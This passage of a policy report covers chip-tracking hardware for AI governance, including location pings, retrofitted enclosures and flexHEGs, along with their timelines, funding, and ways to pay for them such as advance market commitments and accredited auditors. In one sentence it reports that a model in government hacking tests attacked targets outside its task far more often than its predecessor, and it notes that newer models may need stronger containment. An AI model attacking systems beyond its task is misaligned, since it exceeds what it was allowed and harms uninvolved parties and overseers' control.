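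| Tool | Time needed | Basis | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location pings | About 1 year | Estimate by IAPS | Methods that can use existing chips |
| Location pings | 2–4 years | Estimate by Scher and Thiergart | Design and introduction, with governments as possible cheats |
| Retrofitted security processor and enclosure | 1–3 years | Estimate by Scher and Thiergart | Adding them to existing chips or servers |
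| New chips with stronger security | 2–5 years | Estimate by Scher and Thiergart | Production and replacement of most older chips |
| New chips with built-in flexHEGs | 3.7–7.9 years | Estimate by Petrie and Aarne | Redesign, then displacement of older chips from frontier development |
| Meters and similar functions on the chip | 5.5–8 years | Estimate by CNAS, cited by Ansari | 18 months to 4 years of development, then 4 years to spread |
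| Data centre that rival governments trust | 1–6 years | Estimate by Scher and Thiergart | Building it and agreeing that it is secure |
| Standard for signed metadata | About 1 year | Actual time taken by C2PA | From its founding in February 2021 to its first specification |
| Secure test of a commercial model | About 2 years | Actual time since the 2024 pilot | From GPT-2 to a small Gemini model on one chip |

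The two estimates for pings differ partly because they assume different opponents. IAPS wants a check that makes smuggling harder and more expensive, even if some smugglers beat it. Scher and Thiergart have to consider a government that can extract keys in a laboratory, and they think existing chips may not be secure enough. Nvidia introduced optional monitoring software seven months after the bill appeared, which supports the shorter estimate for a basic version.

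Requiring basic pings by law now takes longer than engineering them. If the president signs the Act in December 2026, the final rule won't be due until December 2027, 31 months after the bill's introduction. If a rule requiring new chip designs passed tomorrow, however, suitable hardware would still be years away.

Retrofitting is an attractive compromise, but the shortest estimates of how long it would take seem optimistic. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version of a flexHEG in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Factories would also have to make the parts. The pair expect mass production of even a simpler product, sensors that monitor what chips are doing, to take from many months to a couple of years.

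The C2PA and Gemini entries measure only the time to a first usable result. Four years after C2PA published its specification, many platforms still removed or ignored the metadata. Model watermarks are an even worse precedent. Uchida and colleagues described one in 2017, and regulators still don't have a method they could rely on against a determined thief.

### What happens to AI in the meantime

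The computation used to train the most advanced models has doubled about every six months, according to research cited by Ansari. At that rate it would grow about 170-fold in 3.7 years, the shortest time in which Petrie and Aarne expect redesigned chips to displace older ones. Limited electricity may slow this growth before then, but engineers designing a chip meter today would still have to plan for much larger training runs.

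AI models' abilities and behaviour can change within a single product generation. In AISI's simulated hacking tests, GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its task more than four times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. If a regulator orders a test facility designed for today's models, newer models may need stronger containment by the time it opens.

Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, because companies planned to build huge data centres between 2025 and 2030 and might use them for years afterwards. But they estimated that even if a manufacturer had started work when they wrote in April 2025, chips with built-in flexHEGs would not have displaced older ones from frontier development until some time between the end of 2028 and early 2033. This is a good reason to work on retrofits and better firmware at the same time as new chips.

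### The chips already in use

A new chip design does not change the chips already in data centres. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that these will stay in service through a long transition, leaving a large share of the world's computing power outside any hardware-based rules. It also predicts that this share will fall as new chips spread. How quickly it falls depends mostly on how fast the total stock of chips grows.

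Suppose every chip sold from today has the new function, no older chip can get it, and nobody retires any chips. If the stock grows by a fraction g each year, the share with the function after t years is:

share = 1 − 1 / (1 + g)<sup>t</sup>

If a stock of 1 million chips doubles every year, it will reach 4 million after two years, and the 3 million added, or 75% of the total, will have the function. If it grows by 20% a year, it will reach 1.44 million, and only 440,000, or about 31%, will have the function. Reaching 90% would take about 3.3 years at the faster rate and 12.6 years at the slower one.

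Retiring old chips would speed this up. If owners replaced half of the original chips within the two years, new chips' share would rise from 75% to 87.5% with yearly doubling, and from 31% to about 65% with 20% annual growth. Measuring computing power instead of counting chips would also give a higher share, because new chips are faster.

Delay does more harm when the stock of chips is growing fast, though. Suppose the stock starts at 1 million and doubles every year, but the new design takes three years to develop. By then there will be 8 million chips without the function. Two years later, 75% of a stock of 32 million will have it, but the 8 million older chips will still be in use.

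Some of those older chips matter more than others. Petrie and Aarne cite an investigation by the research group Epoch AI suggesting that a chip generation stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor appears. Older chips could still run finished models or train smaller ones, so they would remain valuable to smugglers. Pings can avoid much of this problem when existing chips already have secure keys, but somebody still has to install the software, and owners of smuggled chips won't do so voluntarily.

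### Who is paying now

Public money has gone mostly to testing and research. The UK government announced £100 million in April 2023 for the taskforce that became AISI. ARIA, a British agency that funds ambitious research, gave its Safeguarded AI programme £59 million, largely to develop mathematical ways to show that AI systems are safe. ARIA also commissioned the flexHEG reports by Petrie and his colleagues.

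The EU and its member states committed more than €220 million over five years from 2023 to facilities where companies can test AI for healthcare, farming, manufacturing and cities. These facilities help companies develop products and weren't designed to contain frontier models. In the US, Congress provided up to $10 million in March 2024 for the AI Safety Institute at NIST, the federal standards agency. MHRA's AI Airlock has less funding, £3.6 million for the next three years, but the money pays for supervised tests of actual medical products.

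The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS in the 2027 financial year. IAPS says even this would not fully make up for the agency's lack of resources. But IAPS's highest estimate for a network of timing servers is $12.5 million a year, less than 3% of the requested budget, which covers all of the agency's work on export controls. The money would probably be well spent. Tavenner reports that CSET's researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and that physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings did.

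Philanthropists have concentrated on other parts of AI safety. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, an American funder now called Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million for technical research, mainly on understanding models and preventing them from misbehaving. That research could improve the tests a regulator runs, but it wouldn't produce a tamper-proof enclosure for a chip.

Some companies already sell related products. GeoComply, which makes location-checking software, says its technology is on more than 200 million devices. Mithril Security and EQTY Lab are developing ways to use secure hardware to prove how a model was trained, according to Petrie and Aarne. These companies could adapt quickly if a rule created more customers, but software that locates phones would need substantial changes before it could check the location of a chip whose owner wants to deceive it.

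### Where customers already want security

The market has produced more of these tools than a simple account of externalities would predict. Nvidia's customers use its fleet-management software to look for faults and overheating, and the same software can report a chip's location. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reportedly tracks its own AI chips across its data centres to protect against theft (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*). Companies also use pings to check that data stays in the country where the law requires it to be kept, according to Semiconductor Engineering.

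Security for models and data has attracted more investment. Petrie and colleagues say that customers' demand for this security led to the development of confidential computing, which also supplies much of the technology for secure tests. In April 2025 they reported that Amazon was working on network cards that would encrypt all traffic between its servers. A regulator could use similar cards to check how chips communicate, so some of the work towards a flexHEG may happen without government support.

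Compliance rules also create demand. *The Chip Security Act* (GeoComply and the American Security Fund, 2026) compares chip tracking with financial sanctions. The US Treasury expects online financial companies to know when a customer is in a sanctioned country, and recommends using location data for this. American authorities have imposed billions of dollars in fines on companies that served people in such places. GeoComply would profit from a similar rule for chips, but the comparison is reasonable, since a bank facing a large fine has a good reason to buy a location check.

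The remote-access rule that BIS issued in November 2026 may have a similar effect on data centres. It applies when a data centre supplies a Chinese company with computing power above a threshold equivalent to roughly 760 H100 chips. BIS expects exporters to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers. If the data centre can't provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the problem before going ahead, according to National Law Review. A cloud company with reliable records should therefore find it easier to buy chips, which gives it a reason to pay for better monitoring.

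This demand is strongest when the owner and the regulator want the same thing. Alphabet wants to know if somebody steals a chip, and a bank wants to avoid a fine. A smuggler wants the location check to fail and may have the chip in a private laboratory. Location checks got their signing key from confidential computing, which Nvidia's customers mostly wanted for protection from hackers and cloud companies. They had much less need for a chip that could resist tampering by its owner.

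## How could governments and firms pay for these tools in advance?

If chip owners won't pay for tamper-resistant chips, a government can fund them before any rule requires them. It can use push funding, which covers research and development whether or not the work succeeds, or pull funding, which goes only to companies that deliver or sell a product meeting a stated standard.

A research grant is push funding. It suits work with an unpredictable outcome, but the funder has to choose which team to back, and the team usually knows more about its chances than the funder does. With pull funding, the government doesn't have to guess who will succeed, but the company has to find the development money itself and loses it if the product fails. Governments often need both, and Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, describe pull funding as a supplement to grants.

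An advance market commitment is a binding promise to buy, or top up the price of, a product that does not yet exist. Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster proposed such commitments in 2004 for vaccines against diseases that mainly affect poor countries. They address the hold-up problem. Suppose a company spends $200 million developing a security module for AI chips, and a government is the only likely customer. Once the company has spent the money, the government can offer barely more than the cost of making each module, and the company will accept because the alternative is to sell nothing. A company that expects this won't invest. *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2022) models the commitment as a solution, because the buyer commits to terms before the company invests.

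Instruments differ mainly in who loses money when something goes wrong.

| Instrument | When the money arrives | Who loses if development fails | Who loses if the product works but few people want it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research grant | During the work | Funder | Funder |
| Prize | When somebody passes a test | Competitors | Sponsor, and a winner with no customers |
| Procurement standard | When a public body takes delivery | Supplier | Supplier, beyond the public order |
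| Commitment to buy | On delivery | Supplier | Sponsor |
| Commitment to top up the price | On each sale | Supplier | Supplier |
| Jointly funded consortium | Every year | Members and government | Members and government |
| Accredited private auditors | When an importer pays for an audit | Audit firm, for any new method it develops | Audit firm, if the government drops the rule |

### What a promise might cost

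The following numbers are invented. The module costs $200 million to develop, and the company earns $100 on each one after paying to make it. The company sees a 30% chance that the government will require the module, which would bring 3 million sales. Without a mandate, it expects to sell none. Its expected earnings are:

0.3 × 3,000,000 × $100 = $90 million

That is $110 million less than the development cost, so the company does nothing. To close the gap, the government could promise to buy a number of modules, Q, if no mandate comes:

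0.7 × Q × $100 = $110 million, so Q ≈ 1.57 million

The government would then pay $157 million if there is no mandate and nothing if there is one, for an expected cost of $110 million. The company would still take a risk, because it would gain $100 million with a mandate and lose $43 million without one. A cautious company might demand a promise of 2 million units, which would rule out a loss and raise the government's expected cost to $140 million.

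These figures exclude manufacturing costs. If each module cost $50 to make, the government would pay another $55 million on average, although it would receive the modules in return.

Suppose development has only a 50% chance of success, and the company won't find out until it has spent the full $200 million. It would have earnings only half the time, so the government has to raise its promise to 4.43 million units. The expected public cost rises less, to $155 million, because the government pays nothing if the module fails.

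The cost falls if the company can find out early whether the design is sound. Suppose the first $40 million of work shows this. The company would then spend $200 million on a success and $40 million on a failure, or $120 million on average if the two are equally likely.

| Case | Units promised | Payment if the module works and there is no mandate | Expected public cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success is certain | 1.57 million | $157 million | $110 million |
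| 50% chance, known only at the end | 4.43 million | $443 million | $155 million |
| 50% chance, known after $40 million | 2.14 million | $214 million | $75 million |
| The same, with a grant for the first $40 million | 1 million | $100 million, plus the grant | $75 million |

With an early test, the government expects to pay $75 million but gets a working module only half the time. Adding a grant moves the risk of early failure from the company to the public and more than halves the purchase promise, without changing the expected cost. This could be a good exchange if the company is a start-up that can't raise $40 million, or if a legislature won't set aside $214 million for something that may never exist.

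The government would also need a use for the modules. At £25,000 each, £400 million would buy 16,000 AI chips, enough to use about 1% of the 1.57 million modules in the simplest case. Most of the modules the government promised to pay for would therefore have to go into other people's chips. The government could pay the supplier $100 for every module that a private data centre installs, but the data centre would still need a reason to install it, such as faster approval of its chip purchases.

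The promise also gives the government a financial reason to mandate the module. If it issues the mandate after the module is ready, it saves $157 million and the company earns $300 million instead, with chip buyers paying for both. Since the government and the supplier would both gain financially from declaring the module good enough to require, somebody else should decide whether it is.

### The pneumococcal vaccine

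In 2007 five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. Gavi, an international vaccine alliance, launched the commitment in 2009. Companies competed for ten-year contracts to supply 73 lower-income countries at no more than $3.50 a dose. In return, each winner received a share of the $1.5 billion as a bonus on its first sales.

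The share depended on how many doses a company promised to make each year. The countries were projected to need 200 million a year, so a company that promised 30 million would get 15% of the fund, or $225 million. GSK and Pfizer each promised that amount in 2010. Kremer and his co-authors, who helped to design the scheme, explain that it rewarded capacity because, with a simple bonus per dose, a company with no competitors could build a small factory and still collect the whole fund, just more slowly. A government that subsidised chip modules would have the same reason to pay for monthly production capacity.

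By 2016 annual deliveries of the pneumococcal vaccine exceeded 160 million doses, and by 2018 nearly half of the target children were getting it. Kremer and colleagues cite an estimate that it saved 700,000 lives. To judge the effect of the advance commitment, they compared the vaccine with one for rotavirus, which Gavi bought over a similar period without such a commitment. Coverage in the poorer countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine. At the rotavirus vaccine's slower rate, 67 million fewer infants would have been immunised against pneumococcus.

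This evidence is encouraging but far from conclusive, because it compares only two vaccines, and the researchers acknowledge that nobody knows what would have happened without the commitment. *Unjournal Evals*, a set of outside reviews of the paper, recommends testing how robust the paper's estimates are. Gavi reports that an earlier independent evaluation found that manufacturers expanded capacity in response to the scheme.

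There is much less evidence that the commitment led to new inventions. Suitable vaccines were already in late-stage trials when donors made their pledge. The one later vaccine, from the Serum Institute of India, qualified in 2019 and had also received substantial push funding. The precedent is therefore most relevant to tools that already work but need wider adoption, such as signed location checks. It offers little evidence on whether a purchase promise would produce a tamper-proof enclosure. In the 2022 model, the best design depends heavily on how far development has got.

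A generous price is also easier to justify for vaccines than for secure chips. Kremer and colleagues calculate that offering $3.50 was better than offering $2 if companies were even 4% likely to refuse the lower price. The calculation depends on a vaccine being worth far more than it costs to make. Nobody has a comparable estimate for a secure chip, so a government would have less reason to risk overpaying. Smugglers would also try to make the module fail, a problem that vaccines don't face from patients.

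### Operation Warp Speed

The US government started Operation Warp Speed in May 2020 to speed up the development of Covid-19 vaccines. It signed purchase orders worth $29.2 billion, many of them before anyone knew which vaccines would work. For example, it agreed to pay Pfizer about $2 billion for 100 million doses if the company produced a successful vaccine. Moderna received development money as well as a purchase order. The government negotiated separately with each company, whereas Gavi had set one price for all of them.

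The first vaccine received emergency authorisation in December 2020, only seven months after the programme began. Companies had expanded their factories while trials were still running, so doses were ready to ship. The purchase orders were only partly responsible, because decades of public research had produced much of the underlying technology, and demand for a Covid vaccine would have been enormous even without the orders.

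A government in a hurry could copy two features of the programme by backing several designs at once and starting production before testing is complete. With chips, this would mean making enclosures that might fail their security tests, and throwing some away. Taxpayers accepted that kind of waste during a pandemic, but they may not accept it for a danger that many of them doubt. The results would also be harder to interpret than those of a vaccine trial. A trial counts infections among tens of thousands of people, whereas a security test shows only that particular attackers failed, and later attackers, unlike a virus, can learn from those failures.

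### SEMATECH and Frontier

Fourteen American chip companies founded the research consortium SEMATECH in 1987, when they were losing sales to Japanese competitors. The US Defense Department contributed about $100 million a year until 1996, and the members roughly matched it. The companies first planned to develop manufacturing methods together, but were reluctant to share their best ideas with rivals. SEMATECH then concentrated on improving the equipment they all bought from suppliers.

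American companies regained the lead in world chip sales in the early 1990s, though economists disagree about how much SEMATECH contributed. In *High-Tech R&D Subsidies*, Irwin and Klenow (1996) estimated that SEMATECH reduced its members' total research spending by about $300 million a year, presumably because they stopped duplicating each other's work. That saving suggests that the companies could have paid for the consortium without public money.

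SEMATECH's members wanted better equipment, but chip companies want location checks much less, so a consortium they controlled might work slowly or choose a weak standard. A consortium would be better suited to confidential computing and shared watermark detectors, because companies also want those for their own reasons. A government that funded a consortium for location checks would need a vote on the specification in return.

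Frontier, a fund that buys carbon removal, is a closer parallel to AI governance in one respect, because few customers have a selfish reason to buy carbon removal. Stripe, Alphabet, Shopify, Meta and McKinsey launched the fund in April 2022 with a commitment of $925 million. It pays some early-stage companies in advance for small amounts of removal, and signs larger contracts that pay only on delivery. In 2023, its buyers agreed to pay Charm Industrial $53 million to remove 112,000 tons of carbon dioxide by 2030, or about $470 a ton. Frontier wants suppliers eventually to charge less than $100 a ton. Many of the deliveries are still due, so it is too early to tell whether its purchases will bring prices down that far.

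AI companies could set up a similar fund for secure test equipment without waiting for legislation. But Frontier can pay by the ton of carbon removed, and there is no comparable unit for security. The companies would also be buying the tools used to check them, which gives them a motive to prefer lenient ones. Frontier's founders have less of a conflict, since they mostly gain a better reputation if the carbon removal is real.

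### Auditors hired by importers

Onni Aarne and Erich Grunewald of IAPS want the companies that import AI chips to pay for checking them. In *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, Grunewald proposes that BIS accredit private audit firms and approve their plans. Importers of certain products would have to hire one of these firms. The auditor would visit data centres at random, count the servers, examine a few closely and report suspected violations to BIS. BIS could make hiring an auditor a condition of an export licence, or exempt buyers that hire one from needing a licence.

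The case for outside help is strong. BIS has one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia and carries out about 1,500 checks a year on all kinds of goods. *When Oversight Findings Lead to More Oversight* (Salehi, 2026) reports that a Commerce Department audit found regulators weren't consistently verifying where controlled exports to China ended up. But according to IAPS, there is no accreditation system for auditors yet.

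Aarne and Grunewald estimate that 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months. They put the cost at about $2.5 million a year, or $2.50 per chip. That is roughly $3,000 per inspection, which seems low if it has to cover travel, staff and a report. Even at $15,000 per inspection, the total would be only $12.6 million a year, or $12.60 per chip.

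The 95% figure assumes that auditors visit sites with more chips more often. They would therefore be less likely to visit a small reseller, even though smuggling is most likely at small resellers and shell companies. BIS could require a minimum number of visits to new and small buyers, which would raise the cost.

Auditors also have a conflict of interest, because a firm that reports its customers may lose them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, tested a remedy on polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. In the experiment, some were randomly assigned auditors who were paid from a central fund, and other inspectors rechecked some of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.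 BIS could copy this by collecting the importers' fees itself and assigning the auditors. Grunewald would let BIS penalise firms that don't carry out their approved plans, but BIS would have to repeat some inspections to catch a firm that visits a site and ignores what it finds.

The programme would need an estimated 6 to 14 BIS employees, though this estimate is very uncertain. They would cost between $1.4 million and $3.4 million a year, based on the $240,000 per employee that the Congressional Budget Office assumed for similar staff.

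Private auditors could also become customers for better technology. An auditor that charges a fixed fee earns more if it can replace some visits with location pings or signed cameras, as long as BIS accepts the results. This would create steady demand without the government having to choose a product. The demand would disappear if a later administration dropped the audit requirement, so it is less certain than a purchase contract.

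### Specifying security in public computers

Britain has already made an advance market commitment for AI chips, though its purpose is to get faster chips rather than to govern AI. The UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) sets aside £150 million to buy new chips for inference (running finished models). The chips will go into a £750 million public supercomputer for researchers. Another £250 million will buy more specialised hardware for it. According to *UK government will buy tech to boost AI sector*, the commitment resembles how Britain bought Covid vaccines and depends on the chips meeting set performance standards. The government planned to award the £150 million in summer 2026.

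This is a lot of money for a start-up. Fractile, a British company that designs inference chips, raised £165 million from investors in May 2026. The published commitment is for performance, though it would have been a good opportunity to ask for security functions too. The hardware plan does include a separate £18 million research programme on hardware security, such as protecting a chip's memory.

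The requirements for the supercomputer's host site also leave out these functions. The *Expression of Interest* (2026) from DSIT, the British technology ministry, asks whether host sites have recognised cybersecurity certificates or can get them by December 2028. It also covers access control, monitoring, staff training and plans for incidents, but doesn't mention chip attestation or location checks. These are criteria for a host site, so the ministry could still require such functions in the chip contracts. The £250 million purchase looks like the best chance to do so, because it is for equipment due to enter service in the 2029–30 financial year.

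A contract could require that every chip:

- has its own secret key and can sign a new random number;
- proves which firmware it is running, with reference values that the buyer can check without the manufacturer's help;
- answers timing requests from landmarks that the buyer chooses;
- comes with permission for independent researchers to attack a sample and publish what they find.

A public supercomputer would be a convenient place to measure how often chips fail a location check despite being where their owner says they are, since the government knows their true location. To test whether a dishonest owner could fool the checks, the government could also lend some of the chips to a team and ask it to make them appear to be somewhere else.

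FedTech's *How Government Can Assure Supply Chain Integrity* (2026) argues that US federal contracts should require suppliers to trace every component of a chip. The article also promotes an Intel product that does this, so it is weak evidence that buyers need such tracing. Tracing components before delivery also wouldn't reveal where a chip went afterwards.

Secrecy may limit how much one buyer's contract helps others. In July 2026, UKRI, Britain's main research funder, cited national security guidance when it took a £275 million supercomputer purchase out of the normal procurement process (UKRI, 2026). This may be justified, but other governments can copy a security requirement only if they can read it. UKRI could publish its attestation requirements while keeping the machine's layout secret.

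### Contracts for readable marks

Governments also buy chatbots and image generators, and could refuse to buy any that don't mark their output. The 2023 US executive order on AI called for guidance on labelling the content that federal agencies produce, and told the officials who write federal purchasing rules to consider changing them to match. President Trump revoked the order before this led to a general contract requirement. It is unclear whether any large public contract now requires marks that outsiders can read.

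Such a clause would be cheap, because the larger suppliers already need marks to comply with European and Californian law. The clause could specify what those laws leave vague. For example, a ministry could require signed metadata on every image, a watermark that a detector still finds in 95% of images after ordinary cropping and compression, and free access to that detector for journalists and courts. The ministry could test a few hundred images before paying. For text, the clause would have to exempt short passages and state that heavy rewriting removes the mark.

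The clause would bind only companies that sell to governments, so it wouldn't apply to people who generate propaganda with an open-weight model. But it would give the public a reliable way to check official pictures and documents, and give suppliers a reason to build detectors that can read each other's watermarks.

Watermarks inside the models are harder to buy in advance, since no method has yet held up well against a determined thief. A prize would suit them better than a purchase order. The sponsor could pay the inventor whose watermark survives longest against hired attackers, and pay the attackers for each watermark they remove. For a watermark that fails, the sponsor would owe only the attackers' fees.

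### Sharing a test facility

A secure facility for testing frontier models has too few users to attract private investors, so governments would probably have to own it. If five countries shared the $20 million facility in the previous section's example, each would pay $1 million a year for four years to build it. They would need to agree in advance who goes first when two countries want urgent tests, and whether one country can see another's results.

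Britain is already paying for some of this work. Its hardware plan adds at least £20 million to the £50 million from ARIA for the Scaling Inference Lab, where companies can test new AI computers on realistic work. DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026) describes a centre that will help develop tools for testing AI systems. AISI has also planned a list of approved suppliers for frontier AI research, according to DSIT's *AI Safety Institute Commercial Framework*. None of these announcements includes a shared facility where a regulator could use its own secret questions to test a developer's secret weights, although the Scaling Inference Lab could probably be extended to do some of that work.

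Another British scheme could pay for parts of these tools that are still missing. Sovereign AI, a government body that supports British AI companies, has up to £100 million to buy research and development from start-ups and smaller firms. The first competitions include work on cyber and national security, according to the UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*. A regulator could use the same approach to order a prototype enclave or sandbox, then buy a full version only if the prototype passed its tests.

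Governments can also buy shares in a company. In November 2026, two British public investors joined a funding round worth more than £500 million for Fractile, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm*. Shares let the public profit if a company succeeds, but a minority shareholder can't force the company to add a feature that its customers don't want. A government that wants attestation in return for its investment should write that into the agreement before paying.

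### Choosing the wrong standard

A promise to buy a tool needs a specification, which can become obsolete before any supplier meets it. Suppose a government had promised in 2023 to buy chips with limits on fast connections. Once developers learned to train small models over ordinary internet connections, those limits would have been less useful than the government expected, but it would still have owed payment to a supplier that met the specification.

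Companies will also try to influence the specification. Kremer and colleagues warn that companies may lobby hard to include their own approach and exclude their rivals', particularly when a product is nearly ready. A company with a finished product has more to gain from lobbying than a researcher with an early idea. Kremer and colleagues suggest having several groups design commitments for different targets and compete for the money.

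It helps if a contract specifies a result instead of a method. For example, it could require proof that a chip is outside China, set limits on false alarms and missed diversions, and let suppliers choose between pings, satellite signals and something new. The buyer would then need a more elaborate test, because checking for a particular part wouldn't be enough. An open specification, which anyone can read and build to without paying for a licence, would also let outsiders point out mistakes before the government commits much money.

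### Paying for something that doesn't work

A module could pass every test in the contract and still fail when a government laboratory attacks it. Vaccine commitments have some protection against bad products, because the countries that receive the vaccine pay part of the price. Kremer and colleagues call this a market test, since a country won't help pay for a vaccine that meets the technical requirements but doesn't suit its needs.

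A market test, in which buyers pay part of the price, would favor weak chip security. A smuggler would choose a module that is easy to defeat, and even an honest owner might choose the cheapest. The sponsor therefore needs an independent test of whether the modules withstand attack.

Cryptographers provide a good model for this. In 2016 NIST invited proposals for encryption that could resist future quantum computers, then let researchers around the world attack them. One candidate, SIKE, survived until 2022, when two researchers broke it in about an hour on a single processor core. NIST had not yet made it a standard, so no government had to replace it. A few consultants testing it in secret might easily have missed the flaw.

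For hardware, the test should measure the cost of defeating each additional chip. If attackers spend $1 million to copy the key from one module, and the next copy also costs $1 million, no smuggler will do it for a $30,000 chip. But if the first attack teaches them a method that costs $100 per chip, they can spread the first million over thousands of chips, and the module has failed. A report that gives only the $1 million figure would not distinguish between these cases.

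The sponsor should also hold back some money after delivery. In the simplest version of the example, it could keep 20% of the $157 million, about $31 million, for two years and pay it only if nobody publishes a cheap attack, or if the supplier repairs the flaw. The supplier would want a higher price for taking this risk. The delay is still worthwhile because independent researchers often need to own a product before they can find its weaknesses.

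Staged payments limit losses early on. A sponsor could pay for a prototype, then an attack test, then a trial in a working data centre, and stop after any of them. This is why the $40 million test in the example reduced the expected public cost from $155 million to $75 million. But the sponsor has to be willing to stop, which may be difficult for officials who have announced a flagship project. An outside panel could decide whether each stage has succeeded. Gavi already does something similar by requiring its vaccines to meet World Health Organization criteria and win approval from an independent committee.

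### Depending on one supplier

A commitment large enough to support only one company may leave the buyer dependent on a supplier that could raise the price of repairs, go bankrupt or sell modules that all share a flaw. But adding a second supplier is expensive. If two companies in the example each spent $200 million and split the sales from a mandate equally, the government would have to promise to buy 2.21 million units from each, and its expected cost would rise from $110 million to $310 million.

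Kremer and colleagues point out that when a vaccine is far from ready, reserving money for later companies weakens the incentive to be first. Competition is more useful once a vaccine is nearly ready. Gavi held back part of its fund, which may have encouraged the Serum Institute to enter with a vaccine it reportedly offered at $2 a dose.

Since start-ups need Nvidia's approval to install location checks on its chips, a government should get Nvidia's written agreement to support an open interface before paying anybody else. The contract could require a supplier to deposit its designs with a neutral party, who would release them if the supplier went out of business. Raconteur's *UK AI growth funding* notes that Britain's plan doesn't reserve its chip purchases for British-based firms. That weakens the plan as support for domestic industry, but makes sense for security because buying from foreign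 companies would widen the choice.

### Tracking that nobody switches off

Once a government has paid for a network that locates AI chips, other agencies will think of uses for it. A system built to find smuggled chips could help a future government monitor political opponents' computers or put pressure on an ally. The supplier would also have a financial interest in keeping the network running. Export controls may end or change, but a function built into millions of chips will stay there, just as the Clipper chip's keys would have stayed in phones.

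Expiry dates can limit this danger if they cover the legal authority, the stored reports and the landmarks' signing keys. A law could end the authority to collect location reports after five years unless the legislature renews it, and require the operator to delete each report within, say, 90 days. The signing keys could expire on the same date as the authority, and chips could reject requests from any landmark without a current key. Anyone who wanted to continue the tracking would then have to issue new keys, which is harder to hide than leaving a server on.

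The purchase contract needs to run longer than the authority to track. Suppliers won't build a factory if the promise to buy could be withdrawn in a year. Gavi has supply contracts that run until 2029, although its pilot finished in 2020. A government could guarantee payment for ten years but let the authority to track lapse after five. If the legislature then decided to stop tracking, the public would pay for some modules it no longer used. But suppliers would be paid either way, which would remove one argument for keeping the tracking.
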